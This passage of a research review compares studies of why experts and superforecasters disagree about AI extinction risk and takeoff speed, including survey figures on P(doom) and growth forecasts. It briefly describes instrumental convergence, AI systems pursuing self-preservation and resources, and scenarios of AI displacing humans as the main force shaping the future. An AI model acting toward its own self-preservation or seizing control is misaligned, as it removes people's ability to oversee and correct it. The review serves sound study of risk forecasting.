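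McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The best one, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, removed about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The best popular question removed less than 0.3%, and one about machines matching human intelligence removed 0.14%.

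The factor of nine is very rough because only eight people did the scoring. The websites also choose questions for their general interest, not for what they reveal about extinction. Still, a prominent AI milestone can be nearly useless as a crux. The superforecasters mostly doubted that AI would cause extinction, so seeing one more impressive AI system would not have changed their estimates much.

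Interviews seem to be a good but expensive way to find informative questions. They don't solve the problem of experts A and B, because here too the experts tended to value questions about alignment and advanced abilities, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm.

### What do people actually dispute?

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) try to find out by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026.

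Two language models separately broke each guest's case into premises and a conclusion, adding premises the guest had left unstated, and a third model merged their results. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. On existential risk, this gave 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions, mostly between people who had never debated each other.

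Some disagreements between two people would disappear if they settled a different one. Koçak and colleagues call the rest "root" disagreements. They compared how often each kind of premise was at the root of a dispute with how often it appeared in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
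| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

People argue about causes and forecasts far more than you would expect from how often they mention them, and about facts only half as much as you would expect. This may be partly because speakers often start from facts that nobody disputes, so in many debates facts would make up a large share of premises and a small share of disagreements. The low figure for values is more surprising. Values and definitions seemed to matter more when the same guests discussed AI companions, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

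Language models made all of these judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how the disagreements were sorted. Koçak and colleagues think the institute's project shows the same pattern, since its participants also differed mainly over forecasts and causes. But Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference that fits none of the five labels. The concerned group was willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, and the sceptics mostly weren't. Two people who differ on this can agree on every premise and still reach different probabilities.

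### Have the sceptics just not heard the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a simpler explanation. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

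Those who knew the idea well were less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The worry may also have come first, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers who did came mostly from a single fellowship programme.

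Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and asked for their views again. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a much weaker test than the one the institute's sceptics went through. They worked through the arguments for a median of 80 hours and could repeat them accurately, but still put the risk near 0.1%. Ignorance can't explain their view, though it may explain why some researchers dismiss the risk.

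### From catastrophe to takeoff speed

None of these studies had people forecast takeoff speed before and after working together. But the dispute about catastrophe turned out to be partly about how soon it might happen. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being. The concerned group gave such an outcome a 40% chance over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave it 30%, but the figures for the period before 2100 were 35% and 7.6%.

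Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. But their median estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and expected robotics, training data and slow adoption to hold AI back. Several of these objections also come up in arguments about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence.

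The concerned and sceptical groups' forecasts of economic growth didn't overlap. For growth above 15% in some year by 2070, the lowest probability from the concerned group was 15% and the highest from the sceptical group was 11.2%. Agreeing on this wouldn't have settled the argument about catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

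Koçak and colleagues found a similar link between pace and risk when they compared two prominent AI researchers, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. One underlying disagreement between the two was whether AI's abilities would grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements depended on it.

The lack of convergence may apply less to forecasts of takeoff speed. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no crux could move them far on average. Forecasts of takeoff speed are rarely that extreme. The institute's cruxes also concerned events some 70 years before the outcome, whereas much of the evidence about takeoff could arrive within a year or two.

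Some evidence has already arrived, but it hasn't brought all the experts together. METR's assessment of Anthropic helped change Lifland's forecasts but left Tadepalli doubtful. Even the AI Futures Model's creators, who share one set of equations, disagreed widely in August about how late an Automated Coder might arrive.
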